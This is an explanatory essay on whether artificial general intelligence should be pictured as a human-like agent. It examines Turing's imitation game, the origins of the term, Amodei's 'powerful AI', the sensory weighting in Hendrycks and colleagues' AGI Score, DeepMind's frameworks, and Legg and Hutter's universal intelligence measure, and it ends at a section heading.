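# Should artificial general intelligence be understood as a human-like agent?

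## What does it mean to model AGI on a human being?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of cognitive tasks. People usually set the required range by what humans can do, but they agree on little else. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how companies and researchers use the term, notes that it has no agreed definition and argues that existing definitions contain value judgements even though they appear purely technical.

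Besides defining AGI, some people picture it as a synthetic person, a single, continuing individual that can talk, see, hear and use a computer, has wants, and perhaps has a body. This is the human-like agent framing. AI researchers use "agent" to mean a system that responds to what it observes by choosing actions over time to pursue goals, so even a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent. The human-like framing adds a lasting self, goals of the system's own, and human ways of sensing and acting.

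An interface is the set of inputs a system can receive and outputs it can produce, such as typed text, images, mouse movements, and commands sent between programs. A modality is one kind of input or output, such as sound or touch, so one interface can include several. Embodiment means having a body, or a fixed, body-like connection to an environment, through which a system senses and acts. A warehouse robot is embodied, but a chatbot isn't, even if it can receive images.

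Most general-purpose AI systems today are built around a language model, a neural network that learned to predict text from a huge body of mostly human writing. An operator can run many copies of the same trained network at once, and each running copy is an instance. The model is connected to a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, manages its memory and carries out its actions. So it isn't obvious what "the AI" refers to when someone measures it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the whole system. They admit that the same model then comes out as more intelligent with a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

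Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour accord with what its designers or users intend. Burnell and colleagues treat it as a matter of what a system tends to do, separate from what it can do. Anthropomorphism is attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human, or designing it so that people will. The field's names may encourage anthropomorphism. Some participants at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began, wanted to call the subject "complex information processing". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* suggests that a drier name like that might have made people slower to see machines as persons.

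### Three claims in one picture

The human-like agent framing runs together three claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the other two.

The yardstick claim is that a system counts as general when it can match people across some wide range of tasks. The organisation claim is that AGI will be organised like a person, with one self, one point of view and lasting goals. The channel claim is that AGI will sense and act the way people do, through speech, sight, a screen and keyboard, or hands.

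The builders of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, measured it against the best human player, so the yardstick was human, though only for one task. But the machine searched through chess positions, had no goals that outlasted the game, and needed a human operator to move the pieces. A single program that ran a power grid for thirty years could fit the organisation claim alone. It would have one continuous memory, a model of the grid that included itself, and the standing goal of keeping the supply steady. But it would read voltages and throw switches, and engineers would judge it by the number of blackouts, since no human could do the job by hand at that speed. The most familiar systems are those that fit only the channel claim. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, points to the speech recognition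 software on a phone, which can transcribe dictation but cannot respond to it intelligently. The software takes in speech and produces text, as a person can, but nobody takes it for a self or expects it to match the range of a human mind.

These claims are logically separate, but they may still be true together in practice. A system that learns from human writing and is used mostly for conversation could well acquire some human organisation. That would depend on how engineers built it, though, and would need its own evidence. A high score on a law exam shows that a system meets part of the human standard, but it is very weak evidence that the system has lasting goals.

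### Turing's interlocutor

Much of the idea of AGI as human-like goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's imitation game. Turing (1950) proposed the game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. An interrogator in a separate room puts written questions to a man and a woman to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Researchers have since run versions of the game with modern language models.

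Turing deliberately left the body out of his test of machine intelligence. He wanted "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, even if chemists could one day make it. He argued that nobody should penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Later in the paper, he considered teaching a machine as one teaches a child, and said that missing legs or eyes need not matter much. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as an example of how education can happen as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

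This decision concerned only the test, and Turing was openly undecided about how to build the machine. He mentions starting with an abstract activity such as chess, and also giving the machine the best sense organs money can buy and then teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought people should try both.

Turing considers the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He calls this objection "a very strong one", but answers that it need not worry anyone if a machine can play the imitation game well anyway. Success therefore counts in a machine's favor, but failure proves little against it. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment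 on the error, but it fits his assumption that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. An instant, correct answer would have revealed that it was a machine, so even in this founding proposal, seeming human can conflict with being good at a task.

Turing's imitation game does not specify how a machine must be organised internally. Turing was willing to admit machines whose own builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. The interrogator does address a single X, asks about the length of X's hair, and expects an answer that begins with "my", but a committee of programs could give that answer if its replies were consistent with one another. Turing requires the player to pass as one individual and does not argue that it must actually be one.

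### Where the term came from

Burnell and colleagues trace the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is mainly about arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". This definition uses human intelligence as a yardstick and requires very little other likeness to humans. He added that such systems might follow the brain's design but did not have to, did not need to be conscious, and would probably be "only roughly anthropomorphic". He also wrote that manufacturers could copy them without educating each copy for twenty years, and could network large numbers of them to work on one large problem.

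Hardly anyone noticed the term. It spread through a second, independent coinage a few years later, which Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, describes. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, and Goertzel asked friends for a title. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The working title had been "Real AI", which Goertzel dropped as too edgy because, as he says in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real too. (The dates wobble. Goertzel puts the suggestion in "2002 or so" and the book in 2005; Burnell and colleagues, with Legg among them, give 2001 and 2007.)

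The book's definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, is very different from Gubrud's. It requires a system to handle many kinds of complex problem in different settings, to learn to deal with problems it wasn't told about when it was built, and to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". This includes much of the organisation claim, but the definition doesn't mention humans. A fully automated war machine with no understanding of itself could be AGI by Gubrud's definition but not by Goertzel and Pennachin's. People who argue about whether AGI "must" be an agent are sometimes just using these two different definitions.

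Early ambitions for AI included physical work. Scientific American recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicting in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. It also describes a later "coffee test", under which AGI arrives when a machine can walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. On the radio programme Science Friday, she said that "cognitive" excludes jobs like fixing plumbing or reroofing a house, which ChatGPT is not going to do. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains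 murky* gives the same sequence and adds a further narrowing, to most "economically valuable" tasks. That phrase echoes the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

Mitchell's account is an expert's reading of the field's history, not a count of definitions, and Turing had already excluded the body in 1950 for reasons unrelated to disappointing robots. If she is broadly right, though, the retreat from physical abilities reflects engineering difficulty and reveals little about intelligence. The resulting standard, "whatever a person can do at a connected computer", specifies both what a system must be able to do and the channels it works through. This makes it easy to assume that a system that does a desk worker's job will do it with a screen, a mouse and a keyboard.

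### Amodei's "powerful AI", clause by clause

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes that desk worker in detail in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He prefers the term "powerful AI" and repeats the definition he first gave in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. The definition deliberately mixes human and non-human features.

He begins by saying that powerful AI is probably similar in form to today's language models, but might have a different architecture or consist of several interacting models. So the definition leaves open whether powerful AI is one model or several.

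The next criterion is ability. The system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. This standard is based on human achievement, but it combines the best work of many people, and no one person meets it. Nobel laureates are rarely outstanding in biology, mathematics and fiction all at once.

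The next clause states the channel claim almost verbatim. The system has "all the interfaces available to a human working virtually", which Amodei lists as text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. Through these it can give directions to people or take directions from them, order materials, direct experiments, and watch or make videos. These interfaces are a minimum, and the wording allows the system to also exchange commands directly with other software, a channel no human has.

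The next property is autonomy. Someone can give the system a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it does the task "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification where necessary. Such a system is clearly an agent, but it is less clearly the agent people usually imagine, because an employee's tasks come from an employer. Saying that a system will pursue an assigned goal for weeks is a much weaker claim than saying it has goals of its own that it carries from one job to the next. Amodei's wording commits him only to the weaker claim.

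The rest of the definition describes how powerful AI differs from a person. It has no body, although it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory could design robots for itself. Amodei doesn't think the lack of a body makes it much less dangerous, since people already often act on behalf of others they have never met. The computing resources used to train the model can also run millions of copies of it. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software. At those speeds, a forty-hour week of human work would take between 24 minutes and four hours. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs.

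Amodei sums all this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The smart employee of the earlier clause has become a population, and it's no longer clear whether the model, a single instance, or the whole collection corresponds to the person. Human beings don't face this question because each person can be identified by their body. Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, but his reason is that the geniuses' motives could lie anywhere from complete obedience to something "strange and alien".

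Amodei also rejects the assumption that a model must pursue one coherent, narrow goal. He says that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas" (the characters a model presents in conversation), from the human writing they train on, and that later training is thought to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal. If that's right, models do acquire some human organisation from the training text. But they acquire it as a range of characters, and he notes that the same model can show different personalities in different circumstances.

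## Do the tests for AGI assume human senses and human ways of acting?

Anyone who writes a test for AGI has to decide how each question reaches the system and what form the answer takes, even if their definition of AGI doesn't mention the senses. So the tests are a good place to check whether people who meant to claim only that AGI must match human ability (the yardstick claim) have also adopted the claim that it must see, hear and act as people do (the channel claim).

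### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It turns this definition into a score using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists built the map over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests follow it.

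Hendrycks and colleagues base ten broad abilities on the theory and give each one 10 per cent of an "AGI Score", with 100 per cent meaning AGI. Within each ability they specify smaller tasks worth a few points at most, with examples and sometimes a pass mark on an existing benchmark. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and two graders may disagree. In people, skill at unfamiliar reasoning problems predicts performance on many other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume the same holds for AI. They weight the abilities equally because they don't want to guess which matter most.

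In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, a score of 27 per cent, and GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent. Those scores are out of date, but newer ones are hard to find. In August 2026 their website for the definition still listed only those two models. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that the later GPT-5.4 would score higher in a good harness, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent.

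### A perfect mind that can only read and write

A system that reasons, remembers and writes flawlessly, but takes in and produces only text, can't score above 72 out of 100. It loses 20 points because it scores nothing for visual processing (recognising, generating and reasoning about images) or auditory processing (speech, rhythm and music). It also loses 8 of the 10 points for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it, because only 2 of those points are for text. Of the other 8, 2 are for sounds, 4 for images and video, and 2 for tasks that combine senses.

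The system loses more points on smaller items in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues test induction, which means finding the rule behind a pattern, with one set of puzzles in words and another in pictures, and the system loses the 2 points for the pictures. It also loses one point on each of five other tasks: recalling a film two days later, reproducing a diagram from memory, naming the objects in a slideshow, sketching many designs in a minute, and moving a pointer. These losses bring its maximum score down to 65.

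Another eight points depend on how strict the grader is. One is for popular culture, where the examples include recognising a face and a song. One is for a card-sorting game that somebody could describe in words. Two are for linking things such as names, faces and voices, although one of the examples could work with written biographies alone. The last four are for speed tests that mix text with pictures or sounds. A grader who withheld all eight would give the perfect text-only mind 57 per cent, which shows how much of the scale depends on the senses. GPT-5 also got 57 per cent, but the match is a coincidence, since the two would earn their points on different parts of the test.

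These totals are sums of the paper's weights and do not appear in the paper itself. A system might recover a point or two through a workaround, such as writing code that draws a picture. The last column below includes only the clear losses.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Perfect text-only mind, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
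| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 65 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and at least 12 of those points came from handling images and sound: 4 for vision, 6 for hearing and speech, and 2 for working memory. So about two-fifths of the measured progress towards AGI was in seeing, hearing and talking. But sensory abilities weren't all the models lacked. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which mostly means remembering things like what somebody said last week and doesn't require sight.

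Applying the same rules to people extends the arithmetic of Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote their tasks for machines. But their standard is an educated adult, and some educated adults can't see or hear. A deaf adult who doesn't speak would lose 10 points for auditory processing, 2 for auditory working memory, and 1 for a task that requires following sounds and pictures at the same time, which leaves 87. A blind adult would lose 10 points for vision, 4 for visual working memory, the same 1 for the combined task, and 6 for the picture puzzles and other small visual tasks, which leaves 79. Helen Keller, whom Turing cited to show that education doesn't depend on particular senses, could score at most 72, the same as the text-only machine, before any of the smaller deductions.

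Nobody would conclude that Keller fell 28 per cent short of general intelligence. An examiner who wanted to know how well a blind woman reasons would replace the pictures with words or raised shapes, because the pictures were only a way to present the problem. It's hard to see why an examiner shouldn't do the same for a machine that reads.

A reasonable reply is that the score measures versatility, and a system that can't see is less versatile. It can't check an X-ray or a photograph of a dented car, which should matter to anyone thinking of using it. But a system without hands is also less versatile, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave hands out, so they need some reason to count sight and not hands.

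### Measuring the mind and not its equipment

They exclude motor skills and touch because, they say, their subject is the mind's capabilities and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". (An actuator is a part that moves things, such as a motor.)

Some of the sensory tasks do fit that reason. Noticing that an animated scene breaks the laws of physics takes more than a good camera. Even one of the speech examples, "Wait, you mean the tickets were free this whole time?", is hard to say naturally without some grasp of how a surprised person sounds.

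The rest of the voice test fits much less well. Voice is worth 3 points: 2 for speech that sounds natural and not robotic, and 1 for conversation without long delays or too many interruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues match each of the other four parts of auditory processing to a named ability in CHC theory, but they name none for voice. The physicist Stephen Hawking spoke for decades through a robotic-sounding synthesiser and often needed minutes to compose a reply. He would have scored zero out of three entirely because of his actuators.

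The pointer task has the same problem. The system has to draw circles with a mouse for 30 seconds, or close browser tabs one by one by clicking on the X. Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't assume that AGI must have a body, so they allow a virtual mouse. The system doesn't need an arm, then, but it still has to work the way a person would. A system that closed every tab at once by sending the browser a command would finish faster, but it wouldn't show the skill being tested.

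The tests cover what a person can do through a laptop. They include text, images, video, sound, speech and the use of a pointer, but exclude touch, balance and grip. This is very nearly Amodei's list of the interfaces available to a person working virtually. The tests also include the quality of a synthetic voice, which would count as equipment if the boundary separated mind from equipment. The boundary is sensible for a test of remote workers, but it reflects modern office work more than the structure of the mind.

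The weights are debatable in the same way. A natural voice is worth 3 points, while planning is worth 1. Transcribing speech is worth 4, as much as deduction, planning and adapting to changed rules combined. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable and recommend reporting a system's whole profile, not only its total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades competing definitions of AGI, credits this family of tests with drawing on a century of test construction and precisely specifying the comparison group, but concludes that the weighting and the treatment of modality "remain discretionary at decision-relevant points".

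The tests also assume a little of the organisation claim. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the same underlying abilities as people, and they are suspicious of workarounds that produce the same results, which they call "capability contortions". Examples include making up for a lack of long-term memory by loading a whole codebase into the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, and making up for unreliable recall by searching documents. They object that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, and that a search tool is no substitute for a memory that keeps updating. They may well be right, but if a workaround fails, a long enough task will reveal that anyway. If some future workaround succeeded, a system could do everything an educated adult does and still lose points for doing it in an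 unhuman way.

### A stricter average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, has almost the opposite complaint, that the scoring is too lenient. An ordinary average lets brilliance at mathematics make up for total amnesia. Fourati replaces it with a generalised mean, in which s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities, each from 0 to 1:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

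When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores matter more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, and at p = −1 the weakest abilities dominate. Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. On that measure GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published 57.)

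In the simple version, the text-only mind scores zero for vision and hearing, 20 per cent for working memory and full marks for everything else. Its ordinary average is 72 per cent, but its geometric mean is about 5 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5. So a flawless reasoner that can't see or hear would rank far below a 2025 model that couldn't store a new memory overnight. The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends on the number used in place of zero. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with one thousandth would raise the text-only mind's score to about 21 per cent.

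Fourati argues that a system's weakest component limits the whole system. This is persuasive for memory, which almost any long project needs, but much less so for hearing, which a system that proves theorems may never use. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but machines may not show the same pattern.

Human tests can also give odd results when machines take them. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports CHC-based tests of eight models and converts each model's answers into an IQ using two methods that psychologists use for people. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest IQ, 121.4, under classical test theory, which uses total scores, but only 80.7 under item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of each question. Item response theory also put GPT-4 slightly ahead of GPT-5, at 101.6 to 100.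 Missing answers may explain some of this, since only 44.5 per cent of GPT-4's responses were valid. Still, a 40-point gap between two ways of scoring the same answers is a good reason not to interpret a machine's score the way we would a person's.

### Google DeepMind's version

In a framework from March 2026, Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does it. Burnell and colleagues note that the split between short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not apply to AI, so they ask only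 how well a system keeps track of information over time. A system could therefore rely on a very large context window, provided it did this well.

They propose testing in three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks, kept private so that no model can train on the answers. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they plot where the system falls in the range of human scores on each faculty, without combining the results into a total score. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. One above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample, and one in the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone in the sample.

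So far this is a plan for a test. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and many of the tasks don't exist yet. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These were the five faculties with the largest gaps, and none of them is a sense.

Burnell and colleagues also say in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each extra one probably helps. They treat text as a separate sense that humans lack. A person reads with the eyes or, in braille, with the fingertips, whereas a language model receives text directly, as chunks converted into numbers. They call this in one way an "easier" version of reading, and ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person reading it on the page would.

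They list LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and image generation as things that some AI systems can do and humans can't. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, award 3 of their 100 points for generating images and short videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish. They concede that people often need tools to show others a complicated image, but include the task because they consider it critical to general intelligence "in the modern era". Their scale is meant to represent well-educated adults, but such an adult would presumably not earn the point for the bear video without a camera or a computer.

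The two groups also disagree about what counts as part of the body. Burnell and colleagues include motor control, which covers controlling a robot, moving a mouse and using tools. They leave touch, smell and temperature out of this first version because it isn't clear how much these matter for intelligence. They measure speed separately from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a full 10 points.

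Burnell and colleagues don't specify in the footnote about modalities how to score a missing sense, and they leave open how evaluators should combine the tasks within a faculty. If an evaluator averages hearing and vision into a single perception score, a text-only system will probably fall below the human median and count as significantly weak. If the evaluator leaves out the senses the system lacks, the same system could do very well. Humans can't take a LiDAR test, so there are no human scores to compare a system's result with. A system can therefore lose marks for lacking a human sense without being able to gain any for having an extra one. Burnell and colleagues say that later versions will need to accommodate such abilities.

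Because they chose to test whole systems, a missing sense is easier to make up for. An engineer could give a text-only model some hearing and some sight by connecting a speech recogniser and an image describer, without changing its reasoning. As with the person with the calculator, the question is whether the system would then be more general or only better equipped.

### Counting tasks or counting wages

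"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind framework from 2023, rates a system by how many tasks it can do and how well, as Todd describes it. It doesn't divide the mind into separate abilities. "Competent AGI" matches the median skilled human at "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including metacognitive ones. A system therefore doesn't have to do physical work to qualify, but the definition doesn't specify which senses it needs. It may or may not need hearing, because "a wide range" doesn't specify how many of the tasks involve listening.

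"Non-physical" is also hard to define. Todd counts piloting a drone among the cognitive tasks at which AI was still worse than almost everyone, but puts making a sandwich under physical capabilities. Both tasks move physical objects, but a drone pilot can work through a screen, so "non-physical" again means what a person can do on a computer.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work" and mentions no senses. It does require autonomy, which the AGI Score hardly tests, since planning earns one point and no task requires the system to have goals of its own. Under the charter's definition, sight matters as much as the paid work that needs it, so no committee has to invent a weight for it. But that weight can change while the AI stays the same. If hospitals and insurers put more of their records into text, a text-only system could do more of their work and would move closer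 to being AGI. The definition also depends heavily on whether "work" includes nursing and roofing. Todd takes it to mean that employers would prefer the AI for almost any job, which would seem to require robots.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions of AGI because a technology can generate billions of dollars, as the iPhone does, without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labour obsolete, and that term does include physical tasks.

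Choosing among these definitions means choosing what to value, and *Unsocial Intelligence* argues for making such choices openly and democratically, with attention to the people a definition leaves out. These include the deaf adult whose score can't exceed 87 and somebody who cares for a parent without pay, since a definition based on economic value may give that work no weight. Some choices are easy to defend for a particular purpose. For example, a company that wants an AI to answer its telephones should give voice far more than 3 points out of 100. But research on human intelligence can't determine the right number for AGI, because CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, most of whom can see and hear.

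## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

If research on people can't settle how much each ability should count for a machine, one option is to define intelligence without mentioning people. Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter, a machine learning theorist, tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot, whatever senses it had. They condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this definition into a formula.

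### A score built from every environment

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends an observation, such as "cold" or "warm", and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The agent sends back an action from a fixed list, such as left, right, up or down. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees how they land, and earns a dollar if it was right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but a good agent would eventually notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. An agent is just a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far, so it can be a program or a person pressing buttons.

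Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that the agent understands language. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, but can give it a treat whenever it does the right thing. Similarly, the designer of an environment sets the goal by deciding what earns a reward. An agent's result in an environment μ is V, its expected total reward there, and Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total can't exceed 1.

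They then have to combine results from infinitely many environments. They can't weight these equally, so they give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The answer 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

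Their measure of simplicity is K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. A trillion zeros in a row have a short program, because a loop can print them, but a trillion random digits almost certainly don't. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum of weight times reward over all the environments that fit these rules and that a computer could simulate:

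Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An invented example with three environments shows how this works. Each has two buttons, left and right. In the first, pressing right earns a reward. In the second, pressing a different button from last time earns a reward. The third, the gate, gives the full reward to an agent that presses left first, whatever it does next, and never gives anything to an agent that presses right first. One agent, the learner, starts with right and then tries different patterns until one earns a reward. The other, the stubborn agent, always presses left. Real programs would be much longer than these.

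| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Stubborn agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternating pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gate | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.325. The stubborn agent scores 1/64, or about 0.016. The learner does badly at the gate through bad luck, but the gate is a complicated environment, so it has little weight in the score.

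Deep Blue would score very low in the full sum, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter show that a very basic program, which keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, would beat it. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its history so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score. They wondered whether a person's score would be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

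Legg and Hutter's definition relies on a human standard about as little as a definition can. It also requires very little of the organisation claim, since it places no conditions on what happens inside the agent. A gigantic table of prepared answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments.

### Interfaces, rewards and the reference machine

The formula requires an interface fixed in advance, though it doesn't require eyes or hands. To compare a bat with a chess program, a tester would first have to give both the same list of observations and actions, and the choice of list could favour one of them. Because the formula's symbols never change, it also has no term for a system that improves by acquiring a new sense or tool.

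Legg and Hutter's definition also assumes that rewards come from the environment. They concede that the physical universe doesn't supply rewards, and that the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. But if the agent controlled its own reward, it could set the reward to the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate model would place a separate goal system between the agent and its environment. That model would still measure intelligence by success at a goal, so a system that knew a great deal and pursued nothing would score poorly. They reply that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences. This reply is less convincing for a system that answers questions when asked, although a tester could turn each question into an environment that rewards correct answers.

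The weighting by simplicity also needs a defence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula.

The measure is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as computable only in the limit, so building a test from it isn't straightforward. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be sound even if testers can only approximate it, as with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. A tester could sample environments, run the agent in each one, and weight the results.

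A deeper difficulty is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer called a universal Turing machine that can run any program. Any such machine can simulate any other when given a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. In 2007 they admitted that a new machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

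### How to put the stubborn agent first

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect could be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they found that the score is "entirely subjective" unless someone can justify choosing a particular machine.

The three environments above can show how the trick works. Suppose an engineer builds a new reference machine that runs the gate whenever a program begins with 0. If a program begins with 1, the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the old machine did. The new machine is still universal, because it can run every old program with a 1 added to the front. But the gate's shortest program shrinks from 6 bits to 1, while those of the other two environments grow from 2 and 3 bits to 3 and 4.

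| Environment | Old weight | New weight | Learner's new contribution | Stubborn agent's new contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pays | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.1125 | 0 |
| Alternating pays | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gate | 1/64 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.1625 | 0.5 |

The stubborn agent now scores three times as much as the learner, though neither agent has changed and both collect the same rewards as before. The learner would still score lower if the infinitely many other environments were added back. The programs for those environments all begin with 1, so together the environments have at most half the weight, and no agent can collect the full reward in all of them.

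Leike and Hutter prove much more general versions of this. For any given AIXI, they construct a scoring machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while agents that take a different first action score almost 1. They can also choose a machine that gives any one agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, almost the highest possible score.

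Leike and Hutter call the machines in their main constructions unnatural, and most people would say the same of a computer with the gate built into it. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt they describe ranks machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but it has no stable solution. They also consider requiring that the machine and some trusted machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the trusted machine. A researcher might reject the gate machine because it ranks a stubborn button-presser above a learner. That's a good reason, but it relies on an idea of intelligence that the researcher had before using the formula, and probably got from watching people and animals.

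Legg and Hutter showed that a precise definition of general intelligence doesn't have to mention humans, but they didn't show that such a definition gives one objective ranking.

### Measuring learning on a human scale

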